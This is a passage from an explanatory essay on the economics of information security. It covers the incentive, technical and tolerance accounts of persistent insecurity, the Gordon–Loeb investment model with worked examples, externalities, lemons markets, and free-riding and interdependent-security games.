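# The economics of information security: whether systems stay insecure because of incentives

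## Why computer systems stay insecure: the question and its terms

Information security is the work of protecting computers, and the data on them, from people who would steal, alter or block them. Security economics applies the tools of economics, above all incentives, to security failures and remedies. The field's central puzzle, according to Moore's guide *Security Economics* (2024), is that society seems less secure than it used to be, although it spends far more on defence.

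The market-research firm Gartner (2014) forecast that the world would spend $71.1 billion on information security that year. Gartner (2025) put the figure for 2025 at $213 billion. Spending roughly tripled in those eleven years, but US prices rose by about a third, so it somewhat more than doubled in real terms. Software Strategies Blog gives the firm's latest forecasts as $247.5 billion for 2026 and $276.1 billion for 2027.

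Many of the defences are old, too. One example is the defence against SQL injection, an attack on the databases behind websites. These databases run commands written in a language called SQL. A careless program pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a command, so someone who types SQL where the form asks for a name can pull out everyone's records. The remedy is to send the typed text to the database separately, marked as data, so that it never runs as a command. In a joint alert with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2024), complained that manufacturers were still shipping products with this flaw after two decades of warnings. Attackers had recently used one such flaw, in a file-transfer program, against thousands of organisations. SQL injection ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third a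 year earlier.

Breaches remain common. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, the most in any of its 19 editions. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 43% of businesses, about 612,000, reported a breach or attack within twelve months. The share was unchanged from the previous survey, according to Reuters' *Over 40% of UK firms suffered cyber attack last year, survey finds* (2026). Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose 26% to almost $20.9 billion in 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026).

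None of these counts measures insecurity cleanly. Verizon counts only the cases its contributors pass on, and it examines more of them each year. Most of the British businesses in that 43% had encountered phishing, meaning deceptive messages. The survey counts attempts that did no damage and misses attacks that firms failed to notice or preferred to hide. Directly comparing spending with attacks is no better. Moore warns that firms that spend more on security often suffer more attacks, plausibly because attractive targets buy more protection. In one study he cites, which accounted for the timing of the spending and the firm's industry, firms with more defences had fewer incidents. Security spending therefore probably does help, but it is harder to explain why so much avoidable insecurity, including SQL injection, remains despite it.

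### The terms

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do something its owner did not intend. A *patch* is a change that removes the flaw. It protects only the systems where someone installs it, and once the manufacturer has announced it, attackers know which flaw to look for. Owners are often slow to install patches. CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are already using, and Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

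An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the decision that caused it. If a factory dumps sludge into a river, the price of its goods leaves out the damage downstream, so customers buy more goods and the factory dumps more sludge than if the price included that damage. Moore's example from computing is the botnet, a network of infected machines that criminals control remotely. The owner of an infected machine may notice very little, while its spam and attacks harm other people, so the owner has little reason to clean it up. Externalities can also be benefits. Ransomware is malicious software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. Every firm that withstands it makes such attacks a little less profitable, which helps even firms that have done nothing to protect themselves.

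A *public good*, such as street lighting, is something people can use without paying and without leaving less for anyone else. Private buyers would provide too little of it because people can benefit without buying it. Security is only sometimes a public good. One firm's defences do not reduce another's, but a supplier can often exclude people who have not paid. Microsoft once offered security updates only to customers with verified licences, but later offered them to everyone.

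*Asymmetric information* means that one side of a deal knows more than the other. The seller of a house, for example, may know that the roof leaks when the buyer does not. Similarly, a software vendor may call its product secure, and may even believe it, but buyers have no good way to check, so they choose on price and visible features. Developers then put their effort into those.

When one side of a market cannot judge quality or risk, worse goods or riskier customers can come to dominate, which economists call *adverse selection*. Moore illustrates it with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. Suppose a town has twenty similar cars for sale, ten worth $2,000 and ten worth $1,000, and buyers cannot tell them apart. A buyer who expects an average car will offer about $1,500. Owners of the good cars refuse to sell at that price, and once buyers realise that only the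 bad cars remain, the price settles at $1,000. The same can happen in insurance. If an insurer cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, and the careless ones are keener to buy, premiums rise and careful firms leave.

*Moral hazard* means taking less care because someone else bears the loss, as a fully insured driver might. Unlike adverse selection, which concerns who makes a deal, it concerns how people behave after making one. Cloud computing, in which a firm runs its systems on a provider's machines, has moral hazard on both sides because neither the firm nor the provider can see how careful the other is being.

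*Liability* is the legal duty to pay for a loss. A shopkeeper who leaves a spill on the floor may owe money to the customer who slips on it. Economists care about liability mostly because it encourages people to prevent losses. A shopkeeper who expects to pay for falls will mop the floor.

Economists usually say that the *least-cost avoider* should pay for a harm. This is the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply, whether or not it is at fault. When thieves take parcels from doorsteps, the thieves are to blame, but the courier could ask for a signature, which is probably cheaper than having every customer wait at home. An economist would therefore be inclined to make the courier pay for missing parcels. The rule is harder to apply when two parties could each take a cheap precaution. If the courier pays for every missing parcel, customers may stop giving clear delivery instructions,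 which is moral hazard again.

### Three accounts of why insecurity persists

On the *incentive account*, insecurity persists mainly because the people who could prevent failures do not pay for them. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer whose 2001 paper launched the field of security economics, wrote in *The Threat* that things break "when Alice guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure".

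On the *technical account*, insecurity persists mainly because secure systems are inherently hard to build. An attacker needs only one mistake in a large program, so its defender has to get every part right. Moore, who usually emphasizes incentives, wrote in 2024 that bug-free code was still impossible.

According to the *tolerance account*, much insecurity persists because removing it would cost more than the losses it causes. Shops likewise tolerate some shoplifting because a guard at every shelf would cost more than the stolen goods. The Gordon–Loeb model, a formula for how much a firm should spend on security, formalizes one version of this idea.

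The incentive and tolerance accounts are easy to confuse because in both, a firm weighs the cost of fixing a flaw and decides to leave it. Suppose a fix costs $100,000, and without it the firm can expect to lose $40,000 and its customers $90,000. The firm will not spend $100,000 to save $40,000, even though the fix would save $130,000 in all. Leaving the flaw is wasteful, and the incentive account explains why it happens. If the customers' expected loss were only $30,000, the firm would make the same choice, but the total expected loss would be $70,000, so leaving the flaw would be the right decision even counting everyone's losses. That is the tolerance account. If the fix costs ten million dollars, or nobody knows how to make one, the technical account explains why the flaw remains, and the tolerance account may well explain why nobody is trying very hard to fix it.

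The disagreement between the incentive and tolerance accounts is largely about the size of the total loss to everybody, which is very hard to measure. Firms hide attacks when the law lets them, and those that disclose attacks tend not to discuss the cost. Losses to outsiders are even harder to trace.

All three accounts can be partly true, even of a single break-in. An attacker might get into a company through a flaw nobody had discovered, move on to a server the company had not patched because the data on it belonged to other people, and finish with a weak password on a machine that was not worth the time to protect. The slow patching in Verizon's figures also fits all three. Organisations may be slow because others suffer the consequences, because patching interrupts work and most unpatched flaws never lead to harm, or because they have too many flaws to deal with. The typical organisation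 had 50% more of these critical vulnerabilities to patch than a year earlier.

### What would tell them apart

Evidence that systems are insecure at one point in time fits every explanation, so it is more useful to look at changes for which the explanations predict different results.

One such change is moving a loss to another party, for instance through a law that makes banks repay defrauded customers. On the incentive account, total losses should fall if the new payer can prevent them, and stay the same or grow if it can't. On the technical account, the total should hardly change, because the new payer doesn't know how to stop the failures either, though it may raise its prices or withdraw the service. It is harder to say what the tolerance account predicts. The new payer might decide that prevention isn't worth the money and cover the losses as a cost of business. Or it might spend more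 on prevention than it saves in losses, and the fall in fraud would then seem to support the incentive account even though society as a whole was worse off. Falling losses are therefore not enough to settle the matter, and the cost of the new defences must be counted too. Reporting may also change, since people have more reason to report a fraud when someone will repay them.

A second kind of change is intervention by a third party, usually an intermediary, meaning a firm that both attackers and victims depend on, such as an internet provider, a domain registrar (which sells website names) or a payment processor. If the incentive account is right, giving an intermediary a reason to act should cut abuse substantially where it could already have acted cheaply. On the technical account, the underlying flaws remain, so attackers should soon find another route. Economists use the term "displacement"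 for this movement of crime to another channel, place or victim. The tolerance account implies that such interventions are worthwhile when one firm's action spares millions of people a small effort each, but not once the easy cases are gone. These predictions overlap more than those for a shifted loss. Some displacement is likely on any account, and the dispute is usually over how much of the crime returns and how soon.

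Finally, security can get cheaper. The clearest forecast comes from the tolerance account, under which people should adopt a defence once it costs less than the loss it prevents, and the insecurity it addresses should then shrink. Under the incentive account, those who bear the losses should adopt it quickly and others slowly, unless it becomes so cheap and automatic that even a weak motive is enough. The technical account suggests that cheaper tools will remove familiar flaws such as SQL injection while new and larger systems bring new ones. The effect also depends on who gets the cheaper tools. Verizon reports that attackers already use generative AI to choose targets, gain entry and write malicious software, so making flaws cheaper to find helps attackers as well as defenders.

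A closer look at each account comes first below, followed by the evidence on these three changes in that order. People now ask the same question about AI safety. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, decide how much to spend on preventing harms that may fall mostly on others, and nobody may yet know how to prevent some of those harms.

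## How much a firm should spend on security: the Gordon–Loeb model

The firm in the earlier example could only buy or refuse a single $100,000 fix. Most security spending is easier to vary, since a firm can pay for more staff hours or monitor more machines, so the firm has to decide how much to spend. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out an answer that security economists still use as a starting point.

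### The model

The model describes a firm protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. Its *vulnerability*, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra on security. The potential loss, L, is the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability of an attack. Without extra spending, the firm's expected loss is therefore vL. The firm chooses z, the number of dollars to spend on security beyond what it already spends.

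Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it, and that no amount of money brings the probability to zero. The simplest formula they use is

S = v / (αz + 1)^β

where S is the breach probability after the firm spends z, and α and β measure how well spending works. When β = 1, the first 1/α dollars halve the breach probability. If α = 1/100,000, for instance, the first $100,000 halves it, and halving it again takes another $200,000.

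The firm gains (v − S)L from lower expected losses and pays z, so it wants (v − S)L − z to be as large as possible. It should keep spending while the next dollar removes more than a dollar of expected loss, and stop when the saving falls to exactly one dollar. The next dollar saves αβvL / (αz + 1)^(β+1). Setting this equal to 1 and solving for z gives the best amount:

z = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1] / α

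If αβvL is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, so the firm should spend nothing.

Suppose β = 1, v = 0.5, L = $1 million and α = 1/100,000. Then αβvL is 5, its square root is about 2.236, and the firm should spend 1.236 × $100,000, or about $124,000. This cuts the breach probability from 50% to about 22% and the expected loss by $276,000. Spending another $100,000 would cut the expected loss by only $69,000 more. Judged by its own costs and losses, the firm is right to accept a better than one-in-five chance of a breach, which illustrates the tolerance account.

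### The 37% rule

The firm in this example spends about 25% of its $500,000 expected loss. Gordon and Loeb showed that under this formula the best amount to spend is never more than (β/(β+1))^(β+1) times the expected loss. This limit is 25% when β = 1 and 30% when β = 2, and it approaches 1/e, about 37%, as β grows. They found the same 37% limit for a second formula, S = v^(αz+1), under which every dollar cuts the breach probability by the same percentage.

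Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved more generally that the rule holds whenever each dollar cuts the breach probability by no larger a percentage than the dollar before, a property called log-convexity. Suppose the firm spends the optimal amount z, leaving an expected loss of R. The last dollar reduced the expected loss by one dollar, or a fraction 1/R of what remained. Every earlier dollar cut the loss by at least that fraction, so the original expected loss vL must have been at least R × e^(z/R). Therefore z/(vL) is at most (z/R) × e^(−z/R), which never exceeds 1/e.

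Log-convexity is a reasonable assumption for a firm that chooses among many small, independent protections, because it will buy the best value first, but a poor one when a fixed sum removes the problem altogether. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, used the formula S = v(1 − z/b)^k, where b dollars buy complete safety. With k just above 2, the best spending comes close to 50% of the expected loss, and Willemson showed how to adjust the formula so that it meets all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions. With k just above 1, which requires relaxing one technical condition, the best spending comes close to 100%. Each dollar then removes about the same amount of risk until none is left, roughly as when a firm replaces an obsolete server, so a firm that gains from spending anything gains most from spending close to the full b dollars.

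Gordon and Loeb had left open whether the rule held beyond their own formulas, and warned that it depended on new spending having no fixed costs. People still use it as a general budget cap, most recently for controls on AI agents in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). That seems unwise without some reason to think the percentage returns diminish.

### Losses that fall on others

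The original model includes only the firm's own loss. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues extended it in 2015 to include losses to outsiders, and concluded that firms left to themselves spend less than the socially optimal amount. Finding that amount only requires replacing L with the combined loss to the firm and outsiders.

Suppose a breach in the earlier example costs society $4 million, of which the firm bears $1 million. The table shows the best spending for the firm and for society, both with α = 1/100,000 and with security spending that is a fifth as effective.

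| How well spending works | Loss counted | Best spending | Breach probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1/100,000 | Firm's $1 million | $124,000 | 22% |
| α = 1/100,000 | Society's $4 million | $347,000 | 11% |
| α = 1/500,000 | Firm's $1 million | $0 | 50% |
| α = 1/500,000 | Society's $4 million | $500,000 | 25% |

In the first case the firm stops at $124,000, although spending another $224,000 would reduce society's expected losses by $447,000. Applying the 37% rule to the firm's own losses would make things worse, because it would cap spending at $184,000, about half of what society needs.

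If security spending is only a fifth as effective, the firm's first dollar saves it exactly one dollar, so it has no reason to spend anything. The socially optimal amount rises to $500,000, because weaker tools require more spending to do the job. No firm would voluntarily spend that much, since it equals the firm's entire expected loss.

The size of the gap depends partly on the courts, since lawsuits can make the firm bear some of the outside loss. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, used legal cases to estimate how large the outside losses are and how much of them the legal system makes firms bear. Networks widen the gap further. In Lelarge's model of connected computers, each owner who invests also lowers everyone else's risk of infection, and total investment is always inefficient. In some versions, an owner's incentive to invest falls as more of the others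 protect themselves.

### Why spending alone cannot settle the argument

The third row of the table makes it hard to choose between the incentive and technical accounts, because both can explain why the firm spends nothing. The firm bears only a quarter of the loss, and its money buys little protection. It would spend something if it bore the full $4 million loss or had the better tools.

The same ambiguity arises when firms do spend on security. Suppose two firms each have v = 0.5 and β = 1, and each spends $50,000. The first has good tools (α = 1/100,000) and would itself lose $450,000 in a breach. The second has poor tools (α = 1/500,000) and would itself lose $1.21 million. An outsider who sees only their budgets cannot tell them apart. But if a breach at the first firm costs society $4 million, that firm should spend $347,000, while if the second firm bears the whole loss from its breaches,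 $50,000 is the right amount.

A firm that spends little on security can also be well protected. If α were 1/1,000, a firm with $1 million at stake would spend only $21,000, and its breach probability would fall to about 2%.

Under Gordon and Loeb's second formula, very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. With L = $400,000 and α = 1/100,000, the firm should spend nothing when v is below roughly 0.1 or above roughly 0.7. Their example of the upper range is a company's plan to sell a division, which so many people know about that monitoring them all would cost more than it is worth. They concluded that managers should normally concentrate on information of middling vulnerability, though under the first formula spending keeps rising with v.

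Changing how much of the loss a firm bears is more informative than looking at its budget. If α = 1/500,000, raising the firm's share of the loss from $1 million to the full $4 million increases its security spending from nothing to $500,000. If α = 1/10,000,000, the firm would spend nothing even if it bore the full $4 million, and spending nothing would also be best for society. The firm's response therefore gives some indication of how well spending works, provided the size of the loss is roughly known.

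### Attackers who respond

Gordon and Loeb assume that the probability of an attack is fixed whatever the firm does, which they noted as a limitation because real attackers look for profitable targets. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, let the attacker choose how many attempts to make, given the cost of each attempt and the prize for getting in. If the system is secure enough, even one attempt costs more than it is likely to earn, so the attacker makes none.

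This can justify spending far more. In one of their numerical cases, scaled up to a $1 million loss, v is 0.75, the attacker also stands to gain $1 million, each attempt costs $100,000, and α and β are as in the first worked example. The firm's cheapest option is to deter the attacker completely, which costs about $688,000. The Gordon–Loeb formula gives $174,000 for the same figures. The best policy can also jump from one type of response to another as v changes, which makes a smooth budgeting rule hard to trust.

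A firm that scares off an attacker may just send the attacker to someone else. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, conjectures that firms may therefore spend too much on their own defences and too little on sharing information about attacks, which helps everyone. Bono does not derive this formally for many competing defenders. If the conjecture is right, whether firms spend too much or too little depends on what they are buying, so the incentive account cannot assume that they underspend.

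The model also excludes catastrophic losses. Gordon and Loeb assume a *risk-neutral* firm, one that cares only about average outcomes, not how widely they vary. They considered this assumption unrealistic for immense losses, where a cautious decision-maker would spend more, and said the model was not meant for protecting national assets.

### How well the model has fared against data

Gordon and Loeb called for researchers to check whether organisations really invest this way. Their own university's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007) reported that researchers had tested the model and "at least partially confirmed" it in several settings. Ebel and Mitra cite one study, which found significant correlations between the vulnerabilities of Japanese local governments and their security investments. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because many other theories would also predict that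 organisations with weaker systems spend differently, and the correlation does not test the 37% ceiling.

Willemson made the more basic objection that there was no reason to think either of the original formulas described any real system. Estimating α would require comparing breaches at similar firms that spent different amounts, but, as Moore warned, attractive targets tend both to spend more and to suffer more attacks. The worked examples above show how the quantities interact, but a manager who plugged in guesses for α and β would get a precise-looking budget with little evidence to support it.

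Callegaro and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, extend the theory from a single decision to attacks that arrive in bursts over time. Other researchers are working on the missing measurements. The *Accepted Papers* (2026) of WEIS, the field's annual workshop, include work on the social cost of corporate data breaches and on how attacks change firms' security spending.

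### Japan's star ratings

Another paper at that workshop applies the model to a government scheme in Japan. Buyers there struggle to see how well their suppliers protect themselves, and suppliers face different demands from every buyer (Kudo, Konno and Inukai, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*). In December 2025 the economy ministry, METI, and the national cybersecurity centre announced a plan to rate companies from three to five stars and publish the results. Three stars require a self-declaration that security experts confirm, four require certification by an outside body, and five are for areas such as defence.

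Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System*, add two benefits to the firm's calculation. A published rating may deter attackers, and it brings business from buyers who require one. The second benefit grows as more of the market adopts the scheme. Spending also has to come in steps, because a firm gets no public credit for improvements that fall short of the next star.

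In the baseline simulation, a breach costs 1 million units of money, a three-star security rating costs 60,000 and a four-star rating costs 75,000. Without the rating scheme, the firm would spend about 39,000 on security. It chooses three stars once about 11% of the market has adopted the scheme, four stars at 66% and five at 98%. If every rating costs 100,000 more, the firm never joins.

Helping beginners by cutting the cost of three stars to 50,000 brings firms in sooner but, more surprisingly, they then never move up to four. The step from three stars to four now costs 25,000 rather than 15,000, while the extra business from a fourth star is worth at most 20,000, and the small gain in security does not cover the difference. Kanai and Matsuura call this the "checkbox compliance trap" and suggest that the government create markets that demand the higher rating.

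They chose these values to make the ratings compete rather than measuring them, so the percentages are not forecasts for Japan. The trap also depends on how they represent a subsidy. In their model, a cheaper three-star rating means the firm buys less protection, whereas an actual subsidy would lower the firm's bill without reducing the required protection. They expect real subsidies to work better than simulated ones.

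## The incentive account: those who could prevent failures do not pay for them

In the Gordon–Loeb model, a firm that bears only a quarter of the loss from a breach may spend far too little on security, or nothing. The incentive account holds that those who could prevent breaches often bear only part of the loss, and that this explains most persistent insecurity. Anderson gave the classic statement of this view in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He argued that insecurity "is at least as much due to perverse incentives" as to a lack of better technical measures, the usual explanation.

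That wording leaves room for technical causes, which Anderson took seriously. He estimated in the same paper that a spare-time attacker who tests a large program for 1,000 hours a year can beat a defender with ten million hours, because the program has so many bugs that the two rarely find the same ones. Engineers had known since the early 1970s that they could address this by keeping the security-critical part of a system small enough to find its bugs. Anderson doubted that the big platforms would do this soon, because it would make work harder for application developers. The technical problem therefore persisted partly for commercial reasons.

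Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), wrote that failures are caused "at least as often by bad incentives as by bad design". Taken literally, this is a claim about frequency, but they did not count failures by cause. Such a count would be hard to make, since many failures have both kinds of cause. One example is Mirai, a botnet of cameras, routers and other connected devices. Woods and Li, in *Security Engineering*, a University of Edinburgh course, give students two explanations of how it infected so many devices. One is that vendors shipped them with default passwords, and the other is that vendors made more money by doing so. Both are true, but the economic explanation is more useful here because it explains why vendors didn't give each device its own password, which they could have done.

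### Harm to strangers

In early 2000, attackers flooded several well-known websites with traffic from computers they had taken over. Anderson repeats the economist Hal Varian's point that people might happily pay $100 for antivirus software to protect their own machines but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop those machines from attacking Amazon or Microsoft.

Suppose 100,000 infected computers do $1 million of damage, and cleaning each one costs its owner $1. Cleaning them all would cost $100,000 and save $1 million. But each owner would be paying $1 to save someone else $10, so few bother. The victim would be willing to pay for the cleanup but has no practical way to find and bargain with 100,000 owners. Varian wanted to charge the network operators instead, since they already deal with these users.

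The $100 and $1 figures are illustrative, and Anderson and Moore's version uses $20 instead of $100. The argument requires only a large gap between the two sums. Car theft provides firmer evidence of spillovers, though in this case they are benefits. Anderson and Moore's later survey, *Information Security Economics*, describes a 1997 study by Ayres and Levitt of LoJack, a system for recovering stolen cars. Once enough owners in a city had installed it, car theft there plummeted because dealing in stolen cars had become too dangerous. Owners without LoJack also benefited, so drivers who consider only the benefit to their own car have too little reason to buy it.

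### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Anderson applied Akerlof's used-car market to security products. In his version, 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones $1,000, and the price falls from $2,000 to $1,000 as the good cars leave the market.

The market collapses only if enough of the cars are bad. If owners of good cars would accept $2,500, buyers would offer that much once three-quarters of the cars were good, and the good ones would sell. So the theory implies that bad products drive out good ones when bad ones are common and good ones cost much more to supply, not in every market. Anderson and Moore think security products are like this. A shopper who can't tell a good antivirus program from a bad one might as well buy the $10 product as the $20 one.

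Often the vendor doesn't know how secure its software is either, which Anderson and Moore call worse than a lemons market. Strictly, it is a different problem, because owners withdraw good cars that they know are good, and a vendor that doesn't know how secure its software is can't do that. The problem arises before the sale, when the vendor decides against paying for more testing because it expects no higher price for the result. Honest sellers would be enough to fix the used-car market, but here somebody would first have to measure security.

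Another problem is that the person choosing a product for a company may not suffer if it fails. Anderson observed that managers often knowingly buy second-rate products from famous suppliers because they are unlikely to be fired for it. Official evaluations could help, but vendors often pay the evaluators.

### Why software ships early

Anderson described markets in which companies gain by releasing products early. A program becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, partly because other companies then write more software that works with it. The first copy may cost millions to produce while later copies cost almost nothing, and users find it expensive to switch to a rival. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm. Anderson therefore thought the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" was perfectly rational.

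Suppose the winner of a market will earn $100 million. A vendor has a 60% chance of winning if it launches now and a 30% chance if it spends six months removing flaws. Waiting would therefore cost it $30 million in expected profit. If the flaws would cost customers $50 million but the vendor only $5 million, it launches now. A rival would otherwise have earned much of that $30 million, so that part is not a gain to society.

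To win such a race, a platform like Windows also has to attract developers to write applications for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Windows 95 and 98 had little security. Windows NT had proper access controls, but most applications ran with full administrator privileges, which made the controls largely irrelevant. Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics: A Personal Perspective*, argued that this happened because Microsoft had to appeal to developers at least as much as to users to beat the Mac and OS/2, a rival system from IBM, not because its engineers were careless.

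Anderson and Moore expect the owner of a dominant platform to add more security than users need, designed to lock them in. Anderson saw an example in Trusted Computing, a plan by Microsoft, Intel and others to add a security chip to PCs, because it seemed better at tying people to Windows and Office than at preventing infections. Microsoft had a strong commercial motive to include it in the next version of Windows, but shipped without it because, Anderson wrote, the company couldn't make it work.

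Early release can benefit customers. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modelled a vendor choosing when to release a program and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. Writing a patch costs about the same however many customers install it, so vendors gain by releasing a buggier product early and fixing it once the market has grown. Even so, a monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. When two firms compete, the one offering customers more value releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first but better support later. If the model is right, some of the haste that Anderson described serves customers, who get to use the product sooner. But infected machines also harm other people, which is a reason to release later than would be best for customers alone.

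### Passing the risk to customers

Companies sometimes shift losses onto others on purpose, whereas the owner of an infected home computer harms strangers unintentionally. One of Anderson's examples is digital signature laws, which moved the risk of forgery from the bank that built the system to the person whose signature was forged. He and Moore also cite research showing that many banks used online banking to pass on risks they had carried with cheques. British banks had done much the same with disputed cash-machine withdrawals.

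In the Gordon–Loeb model, a firm spends less on security when it bears less of the loss from a breach. A firm that can write its own contract terms can shift some of that loss to its customers. It then saves money on both losses and security, and its customers pay for the extra breaches.

Moving a risk to customers can be efficient if they can prevent a loss more cheaply than the bank can, for instance by not writing their PIN on the card. They are then the least-cost avoiders and should bear at least some of the loss. Anderson objects to cases where customers can do almost nothing to prevent the loss. For example, they cannot inspect a bank's computers to check whether it has mishandled a signature.

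Governments face a similar temptation. Anderson imagines a US intelligence agency that has discovered a flaw in Windows. Reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping quiet would let the agency spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese. The agency's chiefs would get credit for successful operations but would probably never learn of attacks on Americans.

### Free riding on shared defences

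When several people protect the same system, each may hope that the others will do the work. The harm depends on how their efforts combine, which Anderson and Moore illustrate with a medieval city. If each family guards one stretch of wall, the city's safety depends on the family that does the least. If champions settle wars by single combat, only the best knight matters. In a war of attrition, everyone's effort counts. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, calls these the weakest-link, best-shot and total-effort cases, and works out what self-interested people would do in each.

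Suppose four firms rely on one system, and each would lose $90,000 if it failed. The chance of failure is 10,000/(10,000 + x), where x is the spending, in dollars, that counts toward protecting the system. As in the Gordon–Loeb model, a firm acting for itself stops spending when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar, which happens at x = 20,000. The four firms together stand to lose $360,000, so spending is worthwhile for the group up to x = 50,000, provided that only one firm has to spend a dollar to raise x by a dollar.

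| How efforts combine | What the firms do | Chance of failure | Best for all four | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | $20,000 between them | 1 in 3 | $50,000 between them | 1 in 6 |
| Best shot | One spends $20,000, the rest nothing | 1 in 3 | One spends $50,000 | 1 in 6 |
| Weakest link | At most $20,000 each | 1 in 3 or worse | $20,000 each | 1 in 3 |

When security depends on the firms' total effort, underspending grows with the number of firms. A hundred such firms would still spend only $20,000 in total, although $290,000 would be best. If one firm had $160,000 at stake, it would spend $30,000 and the others would spend nothing.

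When security depends on the weakest link, identical firms need not underspend, because none can rely on another's effort to replace its own. They may still all settle at a lower level, since no firm gains by spending more than the least careful one. If one of the four had only $40,000 at stake, it would stop at $10,000, the others would follow, and the chance of failure would rise to one in two. Raising everyone's spending to $20,000 would leave that firm about $3,300 worse off and the other three $5,000 better off each, so the three would gain by paying it to spend more.

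Anderson and Moore argue that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but better programmers. One careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability, which is a weakest-link problem, while finding vulnerabilities depends on the total effort of the testers.

The right legal remedy also depends on how the firms' efforts combine. When security depends on total effort, Varian shows that the best outcome comes from fining the party that can prevent failure most cheaply an amount equal to the others' losses. In the example, a firm facing a $270,000 fine on top of its own $90,000 loss would spend the full $50,000. When security depends on the weakest link, making one firm compensate the rest would backfire, because the compensated firms would no longer lose anything from a failure and would stop spending. Courts would instead have to set a standard of care and make only the firms that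 fell short of it pay.

### When protection is worth buying only if others buy it

In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) studied a different problem, using airline security as their opening example. A firm can protect itself against direct attacks but still be exposed through partners that have not protected themselves.

Suppose two firms have linked networks. A firm loses $1 million if it is breached, whether once or twice. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of a direct breach, which then spreads to its partner. Protection costs $180,000 and stops direct breaches but not those that spread from the partner. The table gives each firm's expected cost, including protection.

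| | B buys protection | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys protection** | A: $180,000; B: $180,000 | A: $380,000; B: $200,000 |
| **A does not** | A: $200,000; B: $380,000 | A: $360,000; B: $360,000 |

A saves $20,000 by buying protection if B buys it too, but saves $20,000 by going without if B doesn't, because A may well lose the million through B anyway. Both firms buying is therefore stable, and so is neither buying, although neither buying costs them twice as much. Kunreuther and Heal found that identical firms face these two stable outcomes across a wide range of costs and risks. They also found that the incentive to invest can approach zero as the number of unprotected firms grows. In this example, protection would be worth only about $21,500 to a firm with ten unprotected partners, compared with $200,000 if all its partners were protected.

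This is nearly the opposite of free riding. If a regulator forced one of Varian's four firms to spend $10,000 under total effort, the others would cut their combined spending by the same amount and the system would be no safer. If it forced firm A to buy protection in this case, B would buy it voluntarily. Some security problems may therefore need only a temporary intervention, while others need permanent rules.

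The adoption of safer internet protocols, the shared rules by which computers communicate, suggests that incentives matter in practice. Anderson and Moore noted in 2006 that more secure versions of the systems for looking up website names and routing traffic already existed, but the challenge was getting people to adopt them. Two other security protocols, SSH and IPsec, had spread widely because a firm benefited from using them internally even if nobody else did.

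### What would count against the account

After Anderson gave a talk to cryptographers in 2007, someone posted a message headed *interesting paper on the economics of security* to a mailing list. The sender admired the talk but complained that every economic claim seemed to have an opposing one, and cited the comparison with used cars as a debatable point.

The objection that the incentive account can explain any result has some force. The account fits both weak security on a new platform and excessive security on a dominant one. It also fits both underinvestment and overinvestment. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (La, 2017) cites work showing that firms underinvest when their security benefits others and overinvest when it harms them, as it might by sending attackers elsewhere. Since an explanation chosen after the result can always be made to fit, a theorist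 who wants to make a prediction has to say in advance who bears the loss, how efforts combine and whether one firm's protection helps or hurts the others.

Most internet users seem to go unharmed each year, as Florêncio and Herley (2011) pointed out in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* This counts against the claim that ordinary users are only as safe as their weakest precaution, because attackers should then be ruining most of them. Florêncio and Herley explained that criminals who attack in bulk face the combined effort of everyone they target. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get a criminal into that person's bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs more than it earns.

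Other findings would damage the account more broadly. If it is right, people should remove malicious software sooner when it locks their own files than when it only attacks strangers, provided both kinds are equally easy to notice and remove. Companies should likewise leave fewer flaws in programs whose failures cost them money than in similar programs whose failures cost only their customers. If neither difference existed, incentives would probably not be the main problem. And if buyers had a reliable measure of security and still refused to pay more for safer products, asymmetric information could not be the reason that insecure ones sell.

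Anderson's 2012 retrospective describes a study that tested whether competition makes firms neglect security. The study found that hospitals had significantly poorer information security practices in US cities with competing hospital groups than in cities with a monopoly. This would be expected if hospitals compete on things patients can see. But a monopoly may also be larger and better able to afford security staff, so the result is only modest support for that explanation.

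Some of Anderson and Moore's evidence is weaker still. They note that about 30% of large software projects fail, much as in the past, despite better tools, and infer that the causes are more social and economic than technical. They also say that the failures are bigger than in the 1970s. If better tools lead people to attempt harder projects until the failure rate returns to its old level, technical difficulty explains the pattern just as well.

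## The technical account: secure software is hard to build at any price

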